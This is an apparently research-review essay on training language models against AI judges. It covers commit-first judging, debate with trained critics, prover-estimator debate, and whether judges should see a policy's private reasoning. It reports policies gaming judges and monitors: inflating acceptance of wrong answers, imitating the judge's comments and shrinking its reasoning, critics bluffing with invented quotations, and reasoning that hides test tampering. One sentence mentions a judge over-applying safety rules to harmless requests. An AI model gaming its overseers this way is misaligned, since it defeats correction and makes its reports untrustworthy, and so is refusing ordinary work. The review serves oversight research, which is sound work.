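On open-ended requests, only another judge or a careful reader can tell whether a policy has improved. Zhou instead used grade-school mathematics, where final answers can be checked exactly, and hid that check from both the policy and the judge. In the main experiment, published in July 2026, one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters served as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained through direct preference optimisation to favour the kind of answer it had accepted.

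The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed relative to accuracy, so the inflation came from optimising against the judge. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before training, with a tidy, undecorated structure and incorrect arithmetic.

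An accuracy of 20% is very low for this model. Zhou had made it answer in a format with little room for reasoning, in order to create many errors. When policies could reason normally, they got 76% to 88% right and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Simple algebra explains much of the difference. If a policy is right with probability a, and the judge accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects correct ones at rate m, then

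acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m,

which can never exceed 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time can open a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 85% of the time can open at most 15. The headline result is therefore a worst case for easy mathematics, but it may be closer to the normal case on problems at the edge of a policy's ability.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern with policies that wrote ordinary worked solutions to problems of the same kind. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. Accuracy held steady under the best judge and fell from 33% to 2% under the worst. The short training partly explains the lack of progress, since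 rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5 points and the smaller one's by no detectable amount.

Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the best one accepted about half of them, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. A judge's lead over the policy seemed to matter less than its accuracy. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead failed 2.6 times sooner, though Wang had too few pairings to separate the effects of lead and accuracy.

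In Zhou's experiment, other judges accepted the same errors. After training, a Gemma judge accepted 92% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 76%, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. A strict panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three, partly because the judges' errors were correlated. Training directly against the strict panel made the problem worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

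Even in these conditions, exploitation occurred in only some runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy that judged itself, acceptance became inflated in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when in doubt hardly helped. With the policy's answer visible, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2% on a test of 128 questions, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

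This can work because a judge that reaches its own answer without being influenced by the policy's accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is then at most its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%, and the actual rate was lower because two wrong answers seldom coincide. A rate of 71.9% is far above that limit, which shows that the judge's supposedly independent working had been following the policy's answer.

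Some of the improvement may have come from the judge thinking for longer. In the experiment with the Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem before judging could write up to 2,048 with reasoning switched on. Zhou doesn't report a comparison for that experiment in which both judges had the same token limit.

The method also prevented the deception when used as a training reward. Over three runs in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy on the math problems stayed roughly flat over two rounds of training.

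### When the judge cannot solve the problem

If the judge solves only 30% of the problems, the same ceiling on false positives is 70%, which offers little protection. Zhou tested this on programming problems. Each judge picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved its pick and how often the pick passed hidden tests. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

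Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same split with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to each of four small programming tasks, in rounds that started from the two highest-scoring solutions so far. Half of each score came from Claude Opus 4.8 and half from visible tests. Gozel kept a second set of tests hidden. For two of the tasks, the table counts solutions that scored highly but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each kind. The other two tasks were easy enough for Sonnet that no such solutions appeared.

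| Task | Judge's own answer | Ordinary judging | Committing first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging time intervals | Correct | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading written durations | Wrong | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In one run of the second task, the evaluator gave the solutions nearly perfect scores, but their hidden-test score settled at the same level as the judge's own faulty answer. This method rewards the policy for agreeing with the judge, so where the judge is wrong, the search moves towards the judge's mistake.

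The success on the first task was also less reliable than it looks. In separate trials, Opus solved that task only once in three attempts, so the outcome depended partly on which answer it happened to commit to. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it all three times, and the search produced only four misleading solutions against it even with ordinary judging. The study is very small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but the data are public and the effect is in the same direction as Zhou's.

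Committing first therefore gives up part of what amplification was supposed to provide, because a policy that becomes better than the judge loses reward on every problem that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. If the policy can solve 60% of the problems and the judge 30%, at least half of the policy's correct answers earn nothing, and the policy would earn more by learning to predict the judge's answers. A developer can test the judge on the problems beforehand, as Gozel did for a few pence, but the test requires known solutions, which aren't available when the policy is better than everyone who might check it.

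Open-ended work poses a further difficulty because two good essays don't match. Zhou suggests that judges might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work. Two details of the Meta and Yale study are discouraging. The gold standard's rubrics fixed the criteria before any answer existed, yet policies exploited the plain judge that applied them. Arena-Hard's instructions for technical requests also tell the judge to write its own answer before judging, yet one of the deceptive policies scored 86.2% there. Neither commitment settled the verdict the way an exact match does in mathematics, so the answer being judged could still sway the verdict.

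Few developers use the method even where it would work. Gozel examined 24 relevant default settings in eight widely used judging packages and found none that made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with that answer already in view.

### How much security this provides

Reasoning provides some security in Christiano's sense, because it makes a judge's flaws harder to find. Policies took more training to earn high rewards from judges that reasoned longer, and the Llama policy needed many hundreds of steps to find a strategy that worked on the best judges. But that strategy came from a model with 8 billion parameters and worked on far larger judges.

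In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the number of steps before exploitation was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the exposure. If reasoning halves the rate at which a judge accepts some kind of bad answer, the policy should therefore need about twice as long to exploit it. To last through a training run 100 times longer, a judge would have to be 100 times less likely to accept each kind of bad answer the policy could find. But these runs used crude exploits planted in advance, and the relationship may not hold for deceptions that a policy builds piece by piece.

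By contrast, *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies with a reward model that reasons about each step of a solution, and reports better results on competition mathematics than from training on known correct answers. Competition problems have definite answers, so the policies can't have achieved this gain by fooling the judge. In some versions of the set-up, though, policies exploited how the reward counted steps, or distracted the reward model from the real problem and scored close to zero on tests. The researchers could identify the failed versions because they had correct answers to test against, but for essays or research plans they would have had only another judge.

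Developers can also keep updating the judge, which is the nearest practical equivalent of amplification's iteration. An unchanged judge loses accuracy as the models it grades improve, even if none of them is exploiting it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2026) trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Each update needs correct verdicts on the newest answers, which were available in this study because the problems had known solutions.

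## Whether a weak judge can oversee a stronger model with a critic's help

A judge weaker than the policy can approve a wrong answer because it hasn't learned something the policy has. Suppose the policy writes a program that uses a library function that silently skips empty files. If the policy learned about this behavior in training and the judge didn't, the judge has no reason to check how the program handles empty files, however long it thinks. Committing to its own answer first won't help either, because the judge's program will probably have the same fault. Amplification addresses this by letting the overseer consult copies of the policy, which have learned whatever the policy has.

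A critic does a small part of the work of amplification. One copy of the policy answers, a second copy looks for faults, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic chooses what to raise, so the judge doesn't need to know what to ask, but it does need to tell real faults from invented ones. This is hardest in debate training, where the critic earns more reward the more often the judge rejects the answer.

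### Critics that nobody trained

In early debate experiments, the debaters often had information the judge lacked, such as the text of a story, so they could help the judge just by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer but is worse at the task. The researchers paired strong models with weaker ones from the same family and tested them on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. In the most unequal pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

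The strong model wrote an answer, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. Nobody trained this critic or rewarded it for winning, and it often agreed. The experiment therefore tests whether a critic's information helps a judge, but not whether competition between the two copies helps.

About 55% to 78% of the answers were correct, so a judge could look fairly accurate by approving everything. The researchers used macro-F1 to avoid this. For correct answers, the F1 score is

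F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of correct answers the judge approves, b the number of wrong answers it approves, and c the number of correct answers it rejects. A second F1 score treats the wrong answers in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that approved every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because it would score zero on the wrong answers.

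Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics and published the scores for all the formats:

| Task | Critic / judge | Answer only | With the policy's defence | With critic's opening | With critic and rebuttals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
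| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

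The researchers mainly compare full debate with "consultancy", in which the policy defends its answer and no critic replies. On code and puzzles, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. With mathematics included, Elasky and colleagues count gains in five of eight pairs.

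The answer alone is a better baseline for oversight, because a developer can leave out the policy's defence. Against that baseline, the critic's opening statement clearly helped in four of the eight pairings, by 7 to 19 points. The gpt-oss judge on mathematics is one of the five successes, but it scored highest when it saw only the answer. Debate appeared to help it only because the policy's defence had misled it in the other condition.

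A commenter pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, which could exaggerate the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy. Debate still beat consultancy, though some of the gains were much smaller than under macro-F1. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points on both sets of puzzles, by 7.6 on code with the larger Qwen pair, and by 2.5 and 5.0 in the two successful mathematics pairings.

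When a judge supplies the reward for training, approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a correct one, because the policy learns to repeat the mistake. The critics' effect on this error varied widely. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the critic's opening cut wrongful approvals from 17.0% to 7.9% of all answers. With Gemini, it cut them from 13.3% to 9.2% and eliminated wrongful rejections. The Opus critic made its judge much more accurate overall by cutting wrongful rejections from 21.0% to 0.8%, but wrongful approvals rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

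### Checking the critic or copying it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

The researchers tested the first condition by replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that served as critic. This raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 when it saw only the answer, but left it at 0.847 when it also saw the critic's opening. The critic's contribution therefore shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6. Apparently the judge can't rise much above the critic's own ability, so a judge already close to that level has little to gain.

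In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it, so the root's has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 has at least one. The smallest possible total is therefore 2n − 1, but the program being judged rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found that they worked and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge checked this by deriving the bound itself, tried a three-node tree with a total of 3 (the minimum is 5) and rejected the program.

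In another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then drew up a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A language model reviewed samples of the transcripts to see how often judges did such checks when they reached the right verdict. With a critic present, the three judges that benefited on code and puzzles checked in at least 91% of those cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. These two judges also had critics that were no better than themselves, so the five pairings can't show whether the judge's checking or the critic's relative ability matters more.

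Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than these rates suggest. Their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if they copied its verdict. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is due to difficulty, since critics make mistakes on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it, even though they were told to check both sides.

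If the weak judge copies its critic, it has in effect passed its job to a copy of the policy. This works well while the critic reports what it finds, as an untrained critic mostly does. Critics objected to correct answers in 3% to 11% of all cases on code, and in less than 2% on puzzles. But the judge would have no defence against a critic that learned to mislead it.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without them agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. In a preliminary test, the researchers also let a judge ask questions between rounds, and its accuracy didn't change significantly. This is mildly discouraging for amplification, which was supposed to rely heavily on H's follow-up questions. But the problems were short, and the judge could see everything relevant from the start, so it may have had little to ask.

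### Critics trained to win

Elasky and colleagues measured a judge's verdicts on existing answers, while Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on a judge's verdicts to test whether a critic keeps the judge useful when the policy is learning to exploit the judge. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the competition mathematics problems itself. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

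The reasoning judge was instructed to think step by step before naming a winner, and it voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the answer, the policy received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both policy and critic and learned from both roles. At deployment, developers use only its first answer and discard the critique.

Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge despite the reasoning and the eight votes, partly by writing passages that looked like the judge's own comments. Over the run, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights were frozen, so the policy had learned to write answers that made the judge reason less. This is a serious problem for the equivalence view because the policy partly controls how much the judge reasons.

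The policy's accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.63% with the judge alone and at 74.74% with a critic. A policy trained on the true answers peaked at 77.30%. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. This percentage is less certain than it looks. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, but there was only one run on the true answers. If that run's peak had been a point higher, the critic would have recovered 37%.

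With the judge alone, the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined as training continued, while with a critic it levelled off and stayed near its best. This difference matters more than two extra points at the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when a policy has peaked and may train it for too long. Debate training was slower, however, because half of each batch trained the critic, and Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable.

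Some of the critic's objections helped the judge catch real errors. In one problem, the policy had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered with the smallest value allowed by a necessary condition, without checking that any such numbers reached it. The critic pointed out that none did, and the judge rejected the answer. Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

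The critic was instructed to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did later. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, because both kinds of critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer.

Kenton and colleagues accept one-sided critics, whom they compare to lawyers who argue a case regardless of guilt. They would even let a critic lie, provided that the policy's first answer gets better. This division of labour is reasonable if the judge can see through most lies. But it also means that the critic isn't the informed adviser envisaged in amplification, and the judge can't take the critic's objections, or its lack of them, at face value.

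### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long critiques regardless of their content. The critic also had an advantage because it could fit its attack to the policy's answer, while the policy had to write an answer that would survive any attack.

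A critic that persuades the judge to reject every answer harms the policy, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. If the judge approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, correct answers receive more reward on average, so training favours them. Once the judge rejects everything, neither kind receives any reward, and training can no longer favour the correct ones.

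The remedy was to limit what the critic showed the judge to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further it went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it.

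The 150-word limit on critiques also restricts what the judge can learn. A misplaced minus sign takes one sentence to explain, but a subtle gap in a long proof may need a page. The flaws a weak judge most needs help with are likely to be the ones that can't be explained in so few words. Letting the critic write more when the judge can verify each step might solve this, but nobody has shown that this works.

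Kenton and colleagues found further evidence that giving a critic the true answers is not enough for informed oversight, because the bottleneck is convincing the judge. They trained two critics on solutions from a fixed policy and gave both access to the true answers. The first was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The second was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway.

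### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues also tested a much weaker judge, the same model with its reasoning switched off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by bluffing. It invented quotations from the answer, claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters, which easily swayed the judge.

Letting the policy reply to the critique kept the weak judge accurate for longer and made the policy more accurate. A policy trained with the weak judge, a critic and one reply did nearly as well as one trained with the normal judge and a critic but no reply. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

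This fits with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing. Their critics weren't trained to win, so a reply had few misleading claims to expose. A reply seems useful when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge can't detect this alone. But the policy's replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations.

An extra round of debate can also replace some of a judge's own reasoning. It made up for most of what this judge lost by not thinking, on problems the judge had little chance of solving in 50 words. This is the study's most encouraging result for the view that reasoning judges are a partial form of amplification.

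### Whether the critic needs training at all

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question in 2026 without training any model. For each problem, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which came to more than 50,000 pieces of text. A weaker model then scored each exchange. They could select from this pool to imitate a policy or a critic that had learned to win, and vary the selection pressure on each separately.

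The selection procedure first finds the critique that most lowers the judge's score for each solution, then picks the solution with the highest score after that critique. Suppose the judge scores solution A at 0.9 and solution B at 0.8 when it sees no critique. If the most damaging critique of each lowers A to 0.3 and B to 0.7, a policy that expects a strong critic should choose B. The researchers then checked how often the chosen solution was correct.

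When solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, accuracy fell on programming problems as the selection got stricter, but rose by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding a randomly chosen critique countered exploitation of the judge on programming problems and formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead made almost no further difference. A reply to the critique helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where letting the policy think longer worked better.

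Developers could avoid critics that learn to bluff by using an unoptimised critic, if it were good enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, policies trained against frozen critics did about as well as policies trained with no critic, or worse. The most likely explanation is that training puts more pressure on the policy than choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions, which can only find arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Over a long training run, a policy can develop new arguments and learn which of them a frozen critic always misses.

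Arcadia's judge also differed in that it gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning. Its critics had no private reasoning, so they often reported several false faults before finding a real one. The main experiments covered only 28 problems. Arcadia calls the result on critic training inconclusive, and the long training runs are closer to what developers would do.

Training the critic can teach it to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B as both policy and critic on easier mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training. Accuracy can rise despite the exploitation because a judge that approves only 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones still rewards correct answers five times as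 often as wrong ones. The policy had nearly mastered the problems before training, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, so it is hard to say how the method would do on problems the policy finds difficult.

All of these studies used tasks with definite answers because the researchers needed to know when the judge was wrong. For open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a gold-standard judge instead. This is risky, since the Llama policy in the Meta and Yale study learned to deceive one. A critic might have caught the deception, but nobody has tested this.

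### Faults that nobody can find

These critics attack an answer in one or two rounds. Debate's theoretical promise comes from many rounds, each on a narrower question than the last, as in the dispute over counting primes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a large code change. The critic disputes one function, then one library call inside it, until the judge only has to look up which version of the library the live system runs.

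A weak judge can oversee a stronger model with a critic's help if the critic is honest and can find the faulty step in the model's argument. An honest critic can't do this when a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, which splits an easy question into hard ones so that neither side can find the error, even though the argument must contain one.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds factors of that size in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. If he picks a range at random, he has a one in ten chance of being right. If Alice then splits that range into ten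 and he picks again, the chance that his new range contains the factor falls to one in a hundred.

In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test, but there may be no such test for a false argument about an economic forecast or a research plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020, so debaters don't need a mathematician's skill to produce them.

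One earlier solution was to make the policy write out its whole argument in steps the judge could check. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every line works, which gives up the main advantage of debate. Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
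3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches something the judge can check.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. One of the ranges does contain a factor, but Alice doesn't know which either, so she can't reliably pick a claim for which 90% is wrong. If neither side can locate an error, Bob wins, whereas Alice would have won under the old rules.

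Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob needs only about as much computation as a dishonest Alice to beat her on average. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need vastly more. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her subclaims don't change the conclusion much.

Suppose a claim rests on 20 independent subclaims. If all 20 must be true, lowering each one's probability from 95% to 90% lowers the claim's probability from 36% to 12%. If any 12 of the 20 are enough, the claim remains almost certain either way. Bob can defeat the first kind of argument by being a little pessimistic about every subclaim, but not the second. A programmer can aim for the second kind by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case that the code works doesn't depend on any single test.

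The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting true claims that nobody can support robustly. This is the safer error for training, but it could still be a serious problem. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The policy would have to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected.

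The proof assumes that both sides play well, but training only pushes models in that direction. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first complete test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used long texts, questions with checkable answers, and rewards designed to match the theory. Debate failed, which they attribute to misaligned incentives. One failure on one kind of task doesn't refute the theorem, but the protocol has not yet succeeded in practice.

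### What the judge may see

A judge could get information much more directly by reading the policy's private reasoning. In one of their tests, Kenton and colleagues told the policy to solve each problem correctly in private and then hide an error in the answer it showed the judge. A judge that could read the private reasoning would have needed no critic. Early in training, the policy sometimes even gave itself away in public, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". (It later stopped following the instruction, because solving the problems properly earned more.)

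Kenton and colleagues nevertheless hid each side's reasoning from the judge and from the other side. There is a good argument for this. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, such as a plan to tamper with tests. If the judge also read it and lowered the reward for such a plan, the policy could regain the reward either by not tampering or by tampering without writing about it. Training would favour both, and the second would leave developers with reasoning that no longer reveals the tampering.

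Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge protects it as a source of evidence, but also withholds the information that informed oversight requires. Letting only the critic read the reasoning wouldn't protect it, because if the critic quoted an incriminating passage, the policy would lose reward for writing it and learn to leave such passages out. Elasky and colleagues could safely show the judge the critic's reasoning because no model in their experiment was learning from the verdicts.

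Developers could instead have a separate model read the reasoning and report to people, without affecting the reward. People would then learn that something had gone wrong in a training run, but only after the judge had rewarded the answers involved.

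## Whose standards the judge applies and whether its reasons decide the verdict

In amplification, X was meant to learn what makes a transit plan good from how H weighed the subanswers. Most reasoning judges have no such person to learn from, so their standards must come from another source.

### Where the standard comes from

One source of the judge's standards is human preference labels, which leave the model to infer why people preferred one answer to another. Suppose residents compare transit plans for a few minutes each and tend to choose the one with the glossier map. A judge trained on their choices will learn to favour glossy maps, and if it reasons first, it may call the glossy plan "clearer and better thought out". Longer reasoning would expand that description without removing the preference, because training rewarded only the verdict.

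Labels also depend on who gives them. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 annotators compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. When the annotators were asked which answer sounded more natural, they called 95.1% of the French pairs a tie, but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. The answers may explain some of this, but a gap this wide suggests that people were using "tie" differently. A judge trained on these labels would learn the habits of a few individuals.

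A developer can instead write the standard down, as a rubric or a constitution of general principles. People then choose the words, and the judge decides what they require in each case. If a city's rubric rewards the shortest average journey and leaves out residents who can't walk far, a judge that thinks longer will estimate the average more accurately and more reliably favour a plan that shortens it by dropping those residents' bus route. A judge can also apply explicit rules too broadly, as when Apple's researchers gave one safety questions and it applied them to harmless requests. But people can read a written rule and correct it, which is much harder with a preference stored in a model's weights.

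DeepSeek's judge writes its own principles, so people decide only which verdicts count as correct during training. If bus routes for elderly residents never affected a training verdict, the judge may leave them out in all 32 runs, in which case voting across the runs will not correct the omission.

When a judge learns from a stronger model's verdicts, people choose that model and write its instructions, but they don't examine the rest of the standard the judge picks up. The judge therefore picks up the model's flaws too, as probably happened in the Meta and Yale experiment. Learning to reason at length can then make the judge reproduce a mistaken standard more accurately.

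Kenton and colleagues would have people design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of grading answers. Rules about who speaks, in what order and for how long don't determine how many minutes of other passengers' time an elderly resident's bus is worth, so the weighting still has to come from the judge's training or instructions. Auditors would have to notice when that judgement is wrong, and the judge's written reasons are the most obvious place to look.

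### Reasons that fit a wrong verdict

Even when a verdict is mistaken, the judge's reasons rarely favour the other answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judges wrote rationales for their verdicts, and human readers tried to tell which answer each rationale favoured from its text alone, using 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. When the judge disagreed with the human label, readers picked the judge's answer from 87% of the rationales and the human annotator's from 2%. An auditor who only checks that the reasons support the verdict would therefore pass most of the mistakes. "Mistake" here means disagreement with one annotator, whose work a colleague had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible.

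Longer rationales didn't bring the judges much closer to people. When a judge assessed each criterion in a separate call, its rationales were about 65 words long instead of 33. The longer rationales implied the human verdict slightly less often (49.6% against 52.0%), although they covered slightly more of the reasons people had given. Even these were short, so the results are weak evidence about judges that reason for hundreds of words.

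The judges also seemed to share a standard that differed from the annotators'. The five best judges agreed with one another (0.46) more than with the annotators (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In 57% of those cases, the annotator chose a tie and the judges picked a winner. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to optimize for differences that people consider unimportant.

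### Rewarding the reasons as well

An auditor can instead compare the judge's reasons with those a careful person would give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 language models, using comparisons that people had explained in writing. The study split each explanation into three to seven points and had each judge list five reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, counting each of the judge's reasons towards at most one human point. The best judges recovered only about 40% of the human points. However, a perfect score was impossible on items with more than five points, and a valid reason that the annotator hadn't thought of received no credit.

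The measure distinguished judges with similar accuracy. One request was for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second answer because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that the second left out part of the message. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but found none of the four points, instead praising the answer's emoji and labels. Across the whole set, the models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human points. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model feigning good behaviour. The experiment doesn't show intent to deceive, and o3-mini may simply not have counted the characters.

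They then trained judges with a reward for reasons, which is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the second measures how many human points the judge found and how early it listed them. Suppose people made three points and the judge lists four reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The second number is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points, (1/1 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.56. If the third and fourth reasons matched instead, it would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or about 0.28.

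The table shows the share of human points that the judges recovered before and after training.

| Judge | General tasks | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only verdicts, as J1's training did, made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking details takes effort and apparently earned little extra reward, so the judge stopped doing it. Rewarding reasons as well nearly eliminated one-sided praise and improved the verdicts. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. The gain on creative writing was much smaller, which suggests that the judge learned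 what one group of annotators looks for in one kind of task more than it learned to judge as people generally do.

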